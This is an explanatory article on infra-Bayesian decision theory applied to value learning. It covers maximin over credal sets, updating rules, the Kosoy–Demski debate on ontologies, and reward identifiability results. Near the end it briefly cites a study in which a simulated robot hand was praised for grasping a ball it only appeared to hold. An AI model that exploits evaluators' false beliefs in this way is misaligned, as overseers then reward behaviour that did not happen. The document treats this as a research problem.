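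Refining a hypothesis can never reduce a lower expectation, because Murphy has fewer distributions to choose from. It also preserves some comparisons between actions. A lemma in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) states that if one action is at least as good as another under every distribution in a set, this remains true for any subset. For example, an assistant that wants to match Dana's morning choice does better by preparing tea than by preparing something else under every distribution that Model 1 allows, so no refinement of Model 1 can reverse that ranking.

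Maximin choices do not have this stability. If the traveller who chose the taxi learns that the bus is on time with probability at least 0.85, the bus's lower expectation rises from 7 to 8.5, above the taxi's 8, and she switches. Some distributions in the original set favoured the bus and others the taxi, so a refinement could change which option had the better worst case.

### Stating a utility function in the agent's own terms

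Hypotheses are harder to combine when their ontologies differ. An ontology is the set of objects and properties used to state a model or a utility function. The tea models share an ontology of drinks and times of day, but models of what people care about often don't share one. Kosoy and the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued about this problem in the comments on Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), a post that began as a thought about Armstrong's research agenda.

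Demski argued against a view he called reductive utility, in which a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and an agent's preferences are a computable function from such worlds to numbers. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a method for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks.

He preferred to start from whatever the agent can think about. In a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, probabilities and utilities apply directly to events, such as "Dana has a drink with breakfast", and there need not be any complete worlds underneath. The utilities only have to fit together. For any events E and A,

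U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E).

Suppose breakfast with tea is worth 10 and breakfast with another drink is worth 5. If the probability of tea is 0.8 given that there is a drink, then "a drink with breakfast" must be worth 9. Demski found it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions like these.

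Kosoy agreed that an agent shouldn't have to know microscopic physics before it can have preferences, but she thought it could keep its utility function. The function can apply to the universe as described in the agent's own ontology, which she called macroscopic. The agent can then learn physics as a more detailed model of how macroscopic objects behave. In her scheme, the agent begins with an "ontological belief" that constrains large objects and leaves microscopic ones open, and its prior consists of refinements of that belief. For instance, someone who cares about people has a model of what a person is, with many free parameters, and this model can stay the same as she learns more chemistry.

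Demski objected that leaving microscopic physics open would make the agent too timid. If humans reasoned this way with intuitive physics, they would fear that any experiment creating strange conditions might destroy the world. Kosoy answered that the agent is not completely ignorant of microscopic physics, because each refinement in its prior adds constraints, and Demski accepted this.

How well the answer works depends on the weights in the prior. Suppose an experiment is worth 1 if it goes well, −1,000 if it destroys the world, and 0 if it isn't run. If every refinement puts the risk of destruction at one in a billion, running the experiment has a lower expectation of almost 1. But suppose one refinement does not limit the risk. Murphy then makes destruction certain under that refinement, and the agent refuses to run the experiment if that refinement's weight is above 1/1,001, or about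 0.1%.

Kosoy noted that one could avoid Knightian uncertainty by making every refinement maximal. She argued against this because the agent would then have definite probabilities for everything in the world, including its own actions, which she considered inconsistent with its freedom to choose. She added that the agent would again need a hypothesis that is exactly right.

### Economists and hippies

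Demski also objected that perhaps no fixed partial hypothesis can capture how human value judgements move between ontologies. He proposed something closer to a trader in logical induction, which can respond to each situation as it arises. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market where the traders are computer programs, and it requires that no trader can exploit the prices too easily. Demski would put utility on the same market. He told another reader that even if shares in utility never paid out, they would settle at a subjective value, like collector's items, and trading would make changes in that value increasingly coherent.

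Kosoy asked what made a hypothesis fixed or "individual", since the weighted average of a family of hypotheses is itself a hypothesis. Demski replied by describing two outlooks. In his sketch of the ontology of classical economics, only individuals have utility, each values only their own pleasure, and comparing one person's utility with another's requires an exchange rate, which the market sets implicitly. In the "hippie ontology", energy is an essential part of social life, people and things can have good or bad energy, and two people can be on the same wavelength. He argued that reconciling the values in these outlooks would be neither a mixture nor an intersection of two partial hypotheses, though an intersection might be closer because the outlooks mostly describe different things. The remaining work is philosophical, and he saw no reason to assume it ever finishes.

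Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace its free street party with a ticketed festival. One model forecasts how many people will pay, and the other forecasts the crowd's energy. The intersection of the two models keeps both forecasts but doesn't specify how much crowd energy would make up for a given loss in ticket sales. Mixing the models wouldn't specify this either, because the trade-off belongs to a utility function, not to a forecast.

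Demski's example is therefore good evidence that combining forecasts does not reconcile values, but it doesn't rule out a fixed hypothesis that describes someone who switches between outlooks. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses cover whole histories, so one could include a rule such as "after a meeting with her accountant, Dana judges everything by its price until the next morning". Demski said he would argue this part of his case for "a minute", without wanting to press it, and he did not show that a trader would predict people better.

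Kosoy questioned whether anyone should want to reconcile economics with the hippie outlook. She thought her framework gave at least a good first approximation of what preferences an ideal agent can have, but she treated what preferences humans have as a separate question. Because people are only semi-coherent, she saw no reason why a natural mathematical formalism should settle how to reconcile the two. She would model people as having preferences that change over time, and the AI would learn how they change, since that does not follow from principles of rationality.

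This makes the movement between outlooks something to predict, which partial hypotheses can do in principle. But suppose a value learner correctly predicts that Dana will favour the ticketed festival in January and the street party in June. It still has to decide which preference to act on, and the prediction doesn't settle that.

Learning how preferences change may itself be difficult, as another reader's description of his own choices suggests. He was deciding between a videogame with a friend, some work with a colleague and playing the piano. When his preferences shifted, it felt to him like learning what would actually happen, for example that the friend would sit watching in boredom. He conceded that an observer might more naturally say his values had changed. A system learning these changes would have to distinguish the two explanations, even though both can fit the same behaviour,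 as with the man who picked up the anchovies.

Demski and Kosoy also disagreed about how much an agent's own ontology can express. Demski asked about someone who values beautiful things existing whether or not anyone sees them, since it is unclear which objects this preference is about. Kosoy found the example ill-defined. She could make sense of valuing wild nature, if "wild nature" were part of the person's innate ontology, or of wanting certain computations to have results with some mathematical property called beauty, but she did not know what else the preference could mean. When Demski remarked that even "person" would be hard to write out, she agreed and said she had meant only that some such model clearly exists. Under her proposal, a modeller therefore knows where to state a person's utility function, but not how to find out which ontology the person uses.

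### Kosoy's review

In a later review of the post, Kosoy agreed that the ontology problem is real but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework gave at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and would include a proof of something useful about the resulting agent. Demski seemed to expect logical induction to provide this, but Kosoy thought he had not shown that it could.

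She was also sceptical of his case for utility functions that no program can compute. His example was a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever pushes it and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history day by day can never confirm that the button will never be pushed, so it cannot compute the utility of that history. But an agent can still have an expected utility. If it gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and pushing on day t a probability of 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, the expected utility is 0 at the start and about −7.8 after three days without a push.

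Kosoy's counterexample in the review changes only the probabilities. Someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on round n if the program stops after n steps. This process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pushed equals the probability that a random program eventually stops, which is Chaitin's constant, a number no algorithm can compute. Working with expectations instead of a function on worlds therefore does not always make the calculation possible.

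In the original exchange, she had also pointed out that there may be no best policy with such discontinuous utility functions. If pushing on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, waiting another day would always be better, yet waiting forever would be worth −10. Demski said he would aim to limit the agent's losses instead of finding an optimal policy. He wanted to include every coherent preference so as not to exclude any that humans have, though he had not tested his intuition that this would help. In a later comment, he called the choice his post offered a "false dichotomy for illustration" that had combined separate points about beliefs, utilities and computability.

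The review's main argument against giving up utility functions was infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy had developed since the exchange. She wrote that it solves the ontology problem while keeping a utility function, provided that infra-Bayesian expectations replace ordinary ones. She acknowledged caveats, chiefly the monotonicity principle, which restricts the utility functions the theory permits. The argument concerns what an ideal agent's preferences can look like, so it does not address Demski's doubts about people who are economists at work and hippies at the weekend.

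## How a hypothesis is updated on evidence

Suppose a traveller plans to take the bus if the rain stops and a taxi if it doesn't. If the rain then stops and nothing else has changed, she should still want the bus. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan that was best beforehand still be best after evidence that the plan allowed for.

An agent with a single probability distribution meets the requirement by using Bayes' rule, which removes the outcomes that the evidence excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) calls dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard assumption for an agent with a set of distributions is that it applies Bayes' rule to each one separately. In the example of Ellsberg's urn, this leads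 a maximin agent to abandon its plan.

### Ellsberg's urn in two stages

This time, Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the ball has that colour. (Hanany and Klibanoff work through nearly the same case.)

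Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, and a plan to bet on red wins if it is red or yellow. As in the original urn, betting on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while betting on red guarantees only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

The ball turns out not to be yellow. If the urn holds k black balls, Bayes' rule now gives red a probability of 30/(30 + k) and black a probability of k/(30 + k). Since k can be anything from 0 to 60, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of black from 0 to 2/3. Red now guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 0, so the agent switches to red, even though its original plan already accounted for this announcement.

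The worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls. Before the draw, that urn was not a problem for the plan, because its 60 yellow balls would have won. Conditioning leaves out those winnings. It also leaves out how likely each urn was to produce a ball that wasn't yellow: this urn had only a 1/3 chance, whereas an urn without yellow balls was certain to produce one. More generally, Kosoy explains on AXRP that a maximin plan hedges across possible outcomes, and naive updating then ignores all but one of them.

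### The infra-Bayesian rule

The infra-Bayesian update keeps both pieces of information. It works on a-measures (λμ, b), the scaled distributions with an offset introduced earlier. Let L be 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and let g be the return function, which gives the payoff of each complete history. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, the rule replaces each a-measure as follows:

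(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1−L)g)).

The term μL is the distribution μ with the excluded outcomes removed and the probabilities of the remaining outcomes unchanged. The term μ((1−L)g) is the part of the expected payoff that came from the excluded outcomes, which the rule adds to the offset.

In the urn example, every distribution starts with λ = 1 and b = 0, and g is 1 on yellow. The calculation needs only the two extreme compositions, because the update is linear and so cannot create new corners of the set.

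| Composition | Left on red | Left on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 60 yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 red, 60 black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest value | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The guaranteed values are the same as before the draw, and the agent keeps to its plan. This always happens, because moving winnings from the measure to the offset doesn't change the total under any distribution. Normalization never affects the ranking, and in this example it doesn't change anything else either.

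### The same evidence with a different payoff

Now suppose yellow pays 0. Before the draw, planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3 and planning to bet on black guarantees 0. After the announcement, all the offsets are 0, and the guaranteed values are still 1/3 and 0. The agent rightly prefers red, because if the urn has no black balls, the yellow balls no longer pay out to make up for it.

When it chooses, the agent faces the same two bets as before, with the same original credal set and the same announcement. The only difference is what it would have won on a ball it knows was not drawn. The infra-Bayesian update therefore depends on this payoff, g, as well as on the evidence.

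For a single distribution, this dependence disappears. The yellow payoff adds the same amount to both bets, normalization subtracts it again, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. A Bayesian can therefore update on evidence about the urn before knowing the payoffs. The dependence also disappears for some credal sets. If the urn held exactly 30 yellow balls and 60 that were red or black, the yellow payoff would add the same amount to a bet's expected value under every distribution, so it wouldn't affect the choice.

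The return function also affects the weights in a prior over several hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel proved a counterpart of Bayes' theorem, in which the agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by

E(1 if L, otherwise g) − E(0 if L, otherwise g).

This is how much the guaranteed value rises when the payoff throughout the observed branch goes from 0 to 1. For a single distribution, it equals the probability of the observation.

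For example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to the vague hypothesis about the urn and to a precise one with 30 balls of each colour. The precise hypothesis has a multiplier of 2/3 whatever yellow pays. If yellow pays 1, the vague hypothesis has a multiplier of 1, so its weight rises to 0.6 after the agent observes "not yellow". If yellow pays 0, its multiplier is 1/3 and its weight falls to 1/3. A hypothesis has a multiplier of 0, and so loses all its weight, if the agent's guaranteed value under it is the same whatever happens in the observed branch.

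### Other rules for updating a set

Kovach (2021) places existing rules between two extremes. Full Bayesian updating conditions every distribution in the set, while maximum likelihood updating conditions only those that gave the evidence the highest probability. In the urn example, maximum likelihood updating leaves only the composition with no yellow balls, so the agent bets on black. Kovach's own rule keeps every distribution that gave the evidence at least a threshold probability. The agent then bets on red if the threshold is below 1/2 and on black if it is above 1/2.

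Each of these rules picks the same colour whether yellow pays 1 or 0, so each reverses one of the two plans. The same is true of any rule that considers only the original set, the announcement and the payoffs that are still possible. In economics, consequentialism is the principle of ignoring payoffs that can no longer occur. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) tested it against dynamic consistency in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, and their human subjects followed consequentialism more often.

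Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. They apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, and which ones depends on the decision. In this urn, such a rule could keep the compositions with at least 30 black balls when yellow pays 1, and those with at most 30 when it pays 0. A composition with exactly 30 black balls would work for both. But suppose a third option pays 0.6 if the ball is red or black and leaves the yellow payoff unchanged. To keep its original plans, the agent then needs black's probability to be at least 0.6 in one problem and at most 0.4 in the other, so no composition works for both.

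Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) keep consequentialism and evaluate decisions by working backwards from the last stage, but their agent may care when it learns the result of a bet, even if the result is the same. The infra-Bayesian rule is closer to Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, but it stores the lost payoff in an offset instead of discarding distributions. Kosoy has said an equivalent rule already appeared in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, which described beliefs as rankings of actions.

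### Why an earlier plan should count

A reader asked Kosoy why the agent should side with its earlier self in an example where it sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent could be in either of two environments, to which it assigns no probabilities. In the first, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says; if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

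Always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. Once the coin shows heads, the two answers look equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The offsets from the tails branch, 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, make "tails" the better answer. These offsets apply only if the agent would have said "tails" on that branch. If it would have said "heads", the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would be the better answer. So the update depends on what the agent planned to do in situations that didn't arise, as well as on the payoffs there.

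Kosoy replied that one could raise the same doubt about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective too. She finds it useful to ask how an agent would act if its earlier self could enforce its opinions. She also wants learning algorithms to have guarantees that are defined relative to the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with the prior. She allowed for exceptions where the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own.

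Her favourite illustration on AXRP is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of $499,950. After the coin lands heads, paying looks like a pure loss, so an agent that considers only what can still happen refuses. Someone who finds that refusal sensible will give less weight to dynamic consistency.

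Another reader wanted a formalism that could imitate how people handle such changes, and observed that people are not usually dynamically consistent. This is a problem if the theory is meant to describe a person's own reasoning, but less of one if an assistant uses the theory to form beliefs about Dana. The assistant can update consistently while holding the hypothesis that she often drops her plans.

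### Dilation

Evidence can widen a range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. In the urn, the probability of red was exactly 1/3 before the draw and could be anything from 1/3 to 1 after the report "not yellow". Cases where every possible report widens the range are more puzzling.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. The result is independent of whether Dana likes a certain print, and the probability p that she likes it could be anything from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both facts says "match" if the coin is heads and she likes the print, or if it is tails and she doesn't. Otherwise the friend says "no match". Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of p after "match" and 1 − p after "no match". Whichever the friend says, the probability of heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

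This can leave an agent that conditions every distribution worse off. If it holds a bet that pays 1 on heads, it would refuse to swap the bet for a certain 0.4 before the friend speaks but would accept after either report, so it would do better not to listen. Critics take this as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, connects dilation with wider arguments about choices over time, which he describes as the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics.

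One reply is that the wider range is correct. After "match", heads is exactly as probable as Dana liking the print, and nobody knows that probability. Defenders can add that the ranges leave out part of the belief state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of such summaries in general. For each value of p, the probability of heads still averages 1/2 across the two reports, but the two ranges don't show this.

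Another possible reply is to change the update rule, and the infra-Bayesian rule prevents the loss. Suppose the agent planned to keep its bet after either report and then hears "match". Keeping the bet is worth p/2 plus an offset of (1 − p)/2, for a total of 1/2 whatever p is, while swapping guarantees only 0.2. So the agent keeps the bet, even though the conditional probability of heads still ranges from 0 to 1. Discarding distributions that made the evidence improbable would not prevent the loss, because every value of p gives "match" a probability of 1/2.

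### When the learner doesn't know the utility function

Suppose an assistant bets on the urn for Dana. She gets a prize worth 1 if the ball has the colour the assistant chose, and an opera ticket if the ball is yellow. The assistant doesn't know whether she likes opera. It hears that the ball is not yellow, so she has not won the ticket.

The assistant still needs to know what the ticket would have been worth to her, even though the opera is no longer possible. If the ticket's value v is between 0 and 1, planning to bet on black guaranteed 2v/3 and planning to bet on red guaranteed 1/3. The assistant should therefore choose black if v is above 1/2 and red if it is below.

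A value learner that doesn't know the utility function cannot apply the infra-Bayesian rule as it stands, because the rule uses g to calculate the offsets. Aryal and colleagues avoid this problem by setting g equal to the known payoff function that their agent maximises. A Bayesian assistant could update its beliefs about the urn before learning about Dana's taste in opera, but an infra-Bayesian one can do this only when the unknown payoff doesn't affect the choice, as in the urn with exactly 30 yellow balls.

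Hill raises a related difficulty with maximin, which is that we can't tell from an agent's choices whether its set of distributions is wide because it knows little or because it dislikes uncertainty. He concludes that a theory of updating such sets will have to take values into account, and he thought in 2018 that existing work had not dealt with this. He was concerned with people's tolerance of uncertainty, whereas the missing value in Dana's case is an ordinary preference about opera.

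The assistant could run a separate update for each candidate utility function, but one result would favour black and another red, and it would have no rule for choosing between them. It could instead fix its whole policy before the draw and never update, but it would still need a utility function to compare policies. One way to repair the update rule is to include the unknown part of Dana's utility function in the state of the world, so that a single return function covers every candidate.

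## How uncertainty about the utility function enters the hypothesis

A newcomer to infra-Bayesianism asked on an AI alignment forum whether the theory applies to value learning, where the utility function is uncertain. The newcomer suggested treating the person's utility function as part of the environment. Murphy would then pick the most pessimistic utility function that the evidence allows, along with the most pessimistic facts about the world. A follow-up question was whether such an agent would have any reason to learn more about the person, which depends on how it makes decisions. The replies were informal, but the suggestion is easy to formalize.

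### Pairing outcomes with values

Let ω stand for an outcome and θ for a value parameter, an unknown that fixes which candidate utility function is the person's own. A state is a pair (ω, θ), and U(ω, θ) is the utility of outcome ω to someone whose value parameter is θ. The designer can write down U in advance, since it only lists the candidates. The assistant's uncertainty is about which state is the true one. Its hypothesis gives a credal set C(π) of distributions over pairs for each policy π, and it chooses

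the policy π for which the minimum of E_μ[U(ω, θ)] over μ in C(π) is highest.

Murphy knows the policy, so he can use a different θ against each one.

This solves the opera-ticket problem. Here θ is the ticket's value v, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Because v could be 0, the earlier guarantee of 2v/3 for black falls to 0, below the 1/3 for red, so the assistant plans to bet on red. When it hears that the ball is not yellow, it calculates an offset for each combination of urn and ticket value. The worst case for black is an urn with no black balls and a ticket worth nothing, so black still guarantees 0 and red still guarantees 1/3. The assistant updates once, rather than separately for each v, and keeps to its plan. If it had known from the start that v was at least 0.6, black would have guaranteed 0.4 and it would have planned to bet on black.

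The assistant never observes θ directly. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* states that when the reward depends on a hidden state, the learning problem is in general unsolvable, even if every mistake is reversible. Evidence about θ has to come through a link between θ and something observable, such as "if Dana likes prints, she stops at the gallery window at least half the time". If the credal set allows any behaviour with any θ, watching her doesn't rule out any value of θ.

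A model that fits only one domain fixes U there and leaves a range of possible values elsewhere. Suppose the assistant has a trustworthy model of Dana's taste in food, in which a week of vegetables is worth 1 and a week of ready meals is worth 0. It knows only that a print is worth some θ between −2 and 1. Ordering vegetables guarantees a utility of 1, and adding a print lowers the guarantee to −1, so the assistant doesn't order the print. It would if evidence raised the bottom of the range above 0.

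Armstrong's procedure gave a value of 0 to every world that a preference didn't mention. Using a range of values avoids this default, though someone still has to justify the endpoints. His partial preferences can also be written as constraints on θ. For example, "This print is better than that one, as long as the walls are white" rules out every θ under which the second print is at least as good in a room with white walls, but doesn't constrain how the prints compare in other rooms.

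### Where the candidates could come from

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor made a similar suggestion in a discussion with Kosoy, before infra-Bayesianism existed. Taylor doubted that a procedure for extracting a person's values would work, partly because researchers can't test an estimate of what someone really wants the way they can test a forecast of what that person will do next. Taylor thought there might be a more conservative solution that used a class of models of human irrationality and secured some utility "in a minimax fashion".

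In the notation above, each model in the class turns the observed behaviour into a utility function, and θ specifies which model is right. In Armstrong's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. If she expects to win the hand, she wants the money, but if she expects to lose, she may be in love with Bob and want him to have it. A class that contains both models of her beliefs produces both candidate utility functions, and the assistant looks for an action that is acceptable under both.

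Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher in the discussion, doubted that people imperfectly maximise any fixed utility function. A person might consist of interacting processes with different preferences, or her preferences might depend on the options in front of her. Kosoy replied that a utility function could still be the right standard for judging decisions, since people who notice a bias in themselves usually think "that was stupid", not "I don't know what I want". She expected that one could infer this function from behaviour.

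Reward learning, which infers reward functions from data, already uses sets of candidate reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, translate each piece of feedback into a "feasible set" of reward functions. If Dana says that one course of action is at least as good as another, the feasible set contains every reward function under which this is true. When there are several pieces of feedback, the feasible set is the intersection of their individual sets. Lazzati and Metelli assume no probabilities over the reward functions in the set, so they choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, where the loss measures how badly the action serves its purpose under a given reward function. They also report the size of that loss, since even the best choice may be too risky to use.

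*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) applies maximin itself to a set of reward functions. In its example, an expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. The maximin learner takes the second route instead. Both methods put the uncertainty in the reward function, whereas a credal set over pairs can also cover uncertain facts about the world and relate them to θ.

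### Behaviour doesn't separate goals from mistakes

A class that contains every conceivable model of irrationality is useless, because it rules out no utility function. This follows from a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation, and they divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her skills and biases. The learner must find a pair (p, R) that produces the behaviour it knows.

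For any reward function R, some planner fits the person's behaviour. One example is a planner that produces this behaviour whatever reward function it receives. Watching the person in more situations can't help identify R, since the learner already knows how she behaves in all of them.

The usual remedy for such results is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any pair that fits also yields the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

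- The person wants nothing, and her planner ignores rewards.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the highest immediate reward.
- Her rewards are the negatives of those, and she always picks the lowest.

Reversing both halves of a pair, so that the person has the opposite preferences but plans as if they were reversed, never changes the behaviour and adds only a few instructions. Favouring simpler pairs therefore barely helps to distinguish R from −R. These results depend on the programming language, since a contrived one could make the true pair very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as negation are short. They argue only informally that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. The true pair would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people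 will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Now suppose an assistant's set of candidates contains both R and −R. A policy with expected reward E[R] under the first has −E[R] under the second, so its guarantee is the smaller of the two:

min(E[R], −E[R]) = −|E[R]|.

This is never above 0, and it equals 0 only when E[R] does. In an invented example, the assistant is planning Dana's Saturday.

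| Plan | Value under R | Value under −R | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Evening at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dentist | −3 | 3 | −3 |

The assistant keeps Dana at home, which is neither good nor bad for her. This choice depends on where the zero lies. Adding 3 to all the values under R doesn't change what Dana prefers, but the guarantees become −8, −3 and 0, and the assistant sends her to the dentist. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which sets the zero by convention.

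They also cite an earlier result that, for any policy, some reward function gives at least half the largest possible regret. This is because a plan's shortfall from the best plan under R and its shortfall under −R always add up to the gap between the best and worst plans. That gap is 8 here, so at least one of the two shortfalls must be 4 or more. The concert has shortfalls of 0 and 8, and the evening at home has 5 and 3.

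A Bayesian who assigns probability q to R and 1 − q to −R values each plan at (2q − 1)E[R]. At q = 0.51 she chooses the concert, which is sensible only if she has a reason for the 0.51. A credal set allows a weaker assumption. If the assistant assumes only that R is right with probability at least 0.6, the concert guarantees 0.2 × 5 = 1, the evening at home guarantees 0, and the dentist guarantees −3. The assistant therefore chooses the concert, and would still choose it if 3 were added to R. To escape the stalemate between R and −R, the assistant needs a reason to think that Dana is more likely to pursue her goals than to work against them, but it doesn't need an exact model of her irrationality.

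Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't be learned from observation alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes resource rationality as a source of these assumptions. On this view, many apparent errors come from using limited time and computation sensibly, as when someone acts from habit to avoid planning. Carefully working out how to get the opposite of what one wants is not a sensible use of either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that assuming resource rationality may avoid the problem.

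Armstrong is also fairly optimistic, because people largely agree about when somebody is angry or too drunk to judge well, and a learner could adopt the assumptions behind those judgements. A critic objected that extracting these assumptions from people is no easier than extracting their preferences. Armstrong answered that a learner can look inside the person, because two algorithms with identical outputs may represent different goals. The critic preferred this approach to the alternatives but thought neuroscience was far from making it possible.

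The theorem also means that accurate forecasts don't justify fixing U in a domain. The third absurd pair predicts Dana's grocery orders perfectly while implying that she hates every meal she picks. The assistant could treat vegetables as worth 1 only because it assumed that she buys food she wants.

### What stays open when the model of behaviour is right

Even if the learner knows exactly how a person turns her goals into actions, several reward functions can fit the data, however much of it there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible for several kinds of data.

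| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of courses of action | At least the scale of the rewards |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of action | The scale, "shaping", and rewards for events that can't be reached |
| Comparisons with errors of a known form, including short fragments of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Behaviour with errors of a known form | "Shaping", and how reward is divided among an action's possible results |

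Shaping means adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it on leaving. A reward function that gives Dana 5 for arriving at work and subtracts 5 when she goes home leads to the same choices as one that does neither, provided the amounts are adjusted for discounting.

A person's comparisons reveal more about their preferences when they contain errors than when they don't. The standard error model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal β times the difference in their values, where β measures how consistent the person is. If Dana picks the first option 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, so the difference in value is about 1/β. If she always picked it, nobody could tell whether she liked it slightly better or much better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends on the errors having precisely the assumed form.

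The last row of the table matters most for a model that fits one domain. Suppose Dana gets help half the time she asks for it at work and is refused the other half, and her behaviour shows that asking is worth 5 on average. Help could be worth 10 and a refusal 0, or help 0 and a refusal 10, or help −990 and a refusal 1,000. At home, where asking always brings help, asking would then be worth 10, 0 or −990. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards may depend on results, a reward function learned from such data can take any value in a new environment wherever actions have different results than before. A partial model may therefore put no limits on values in other domains, so the modeller has to impose them. For example, if every result must be worth between 0 and 10, help at home must be too.

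Watching the person in more than one environment can narrow this range. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, under a standard model of noisy behaviour, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant. Another option is to pick one candidate by convention, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does with a normalization rule. This is harmless if the same action is best under every candidate, but otherwise it hides differences that keeping the whole set of candidates would preserve.

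More recent work relaxes the assumption that the model of behaviour is right. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

β_ij(v_i − v_j) + η_ij,

where v is how much the person values each option on reflection, β_ij is how much attention she pays to the difference, and η_ij is a pull towards a default. For any values v whatsoever, some defaults reproduce the data exactly. If Dana picks the first of two films 73% of the time, she may like it better by 1. Or she may like the other film better by 1, while the app preselects the first and so adds 2. The paper concludes that a prior, a larger model or more comparisons can't settle this unless something else separates values from attention and defaults. An experimenter might do so by changing which film the app preselects.

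In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study mistakes in human feedback that come from false beliefs about an AI's behavior. In an experiment they cite, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner with a model of their beliefs can attribute the praise to grasping. But if evaluators always believe that grasping and lifting occur together, their feedback determines only the combined value of the two.

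Lang and Forré show that a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model allows, and if feedback still determines the values within it. This resembles Taylor's hope of using a class of models without committing to one member. But simply enlarging a class makes the second condition harder to meet.

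### The problem of scale

A set of utility functions contains a hidden assumption about how their units compare. Suppose there are two candidates, θ1 and θ2, and two options.

| Option | θ1 | θ2 | Lowest value | θ2 times 10 | New lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 |

Maximin picks B at first, but picks A after the values under θ2 are multiplied by 10, even though multiplying a utility function by 10 doesn't change any preference it represents, including preferences between gambles. Adding 1 to both values under θ2 also switches the choice to A. After either change, Murphy never selects θ2, because it no longer gives the worst case for any option.

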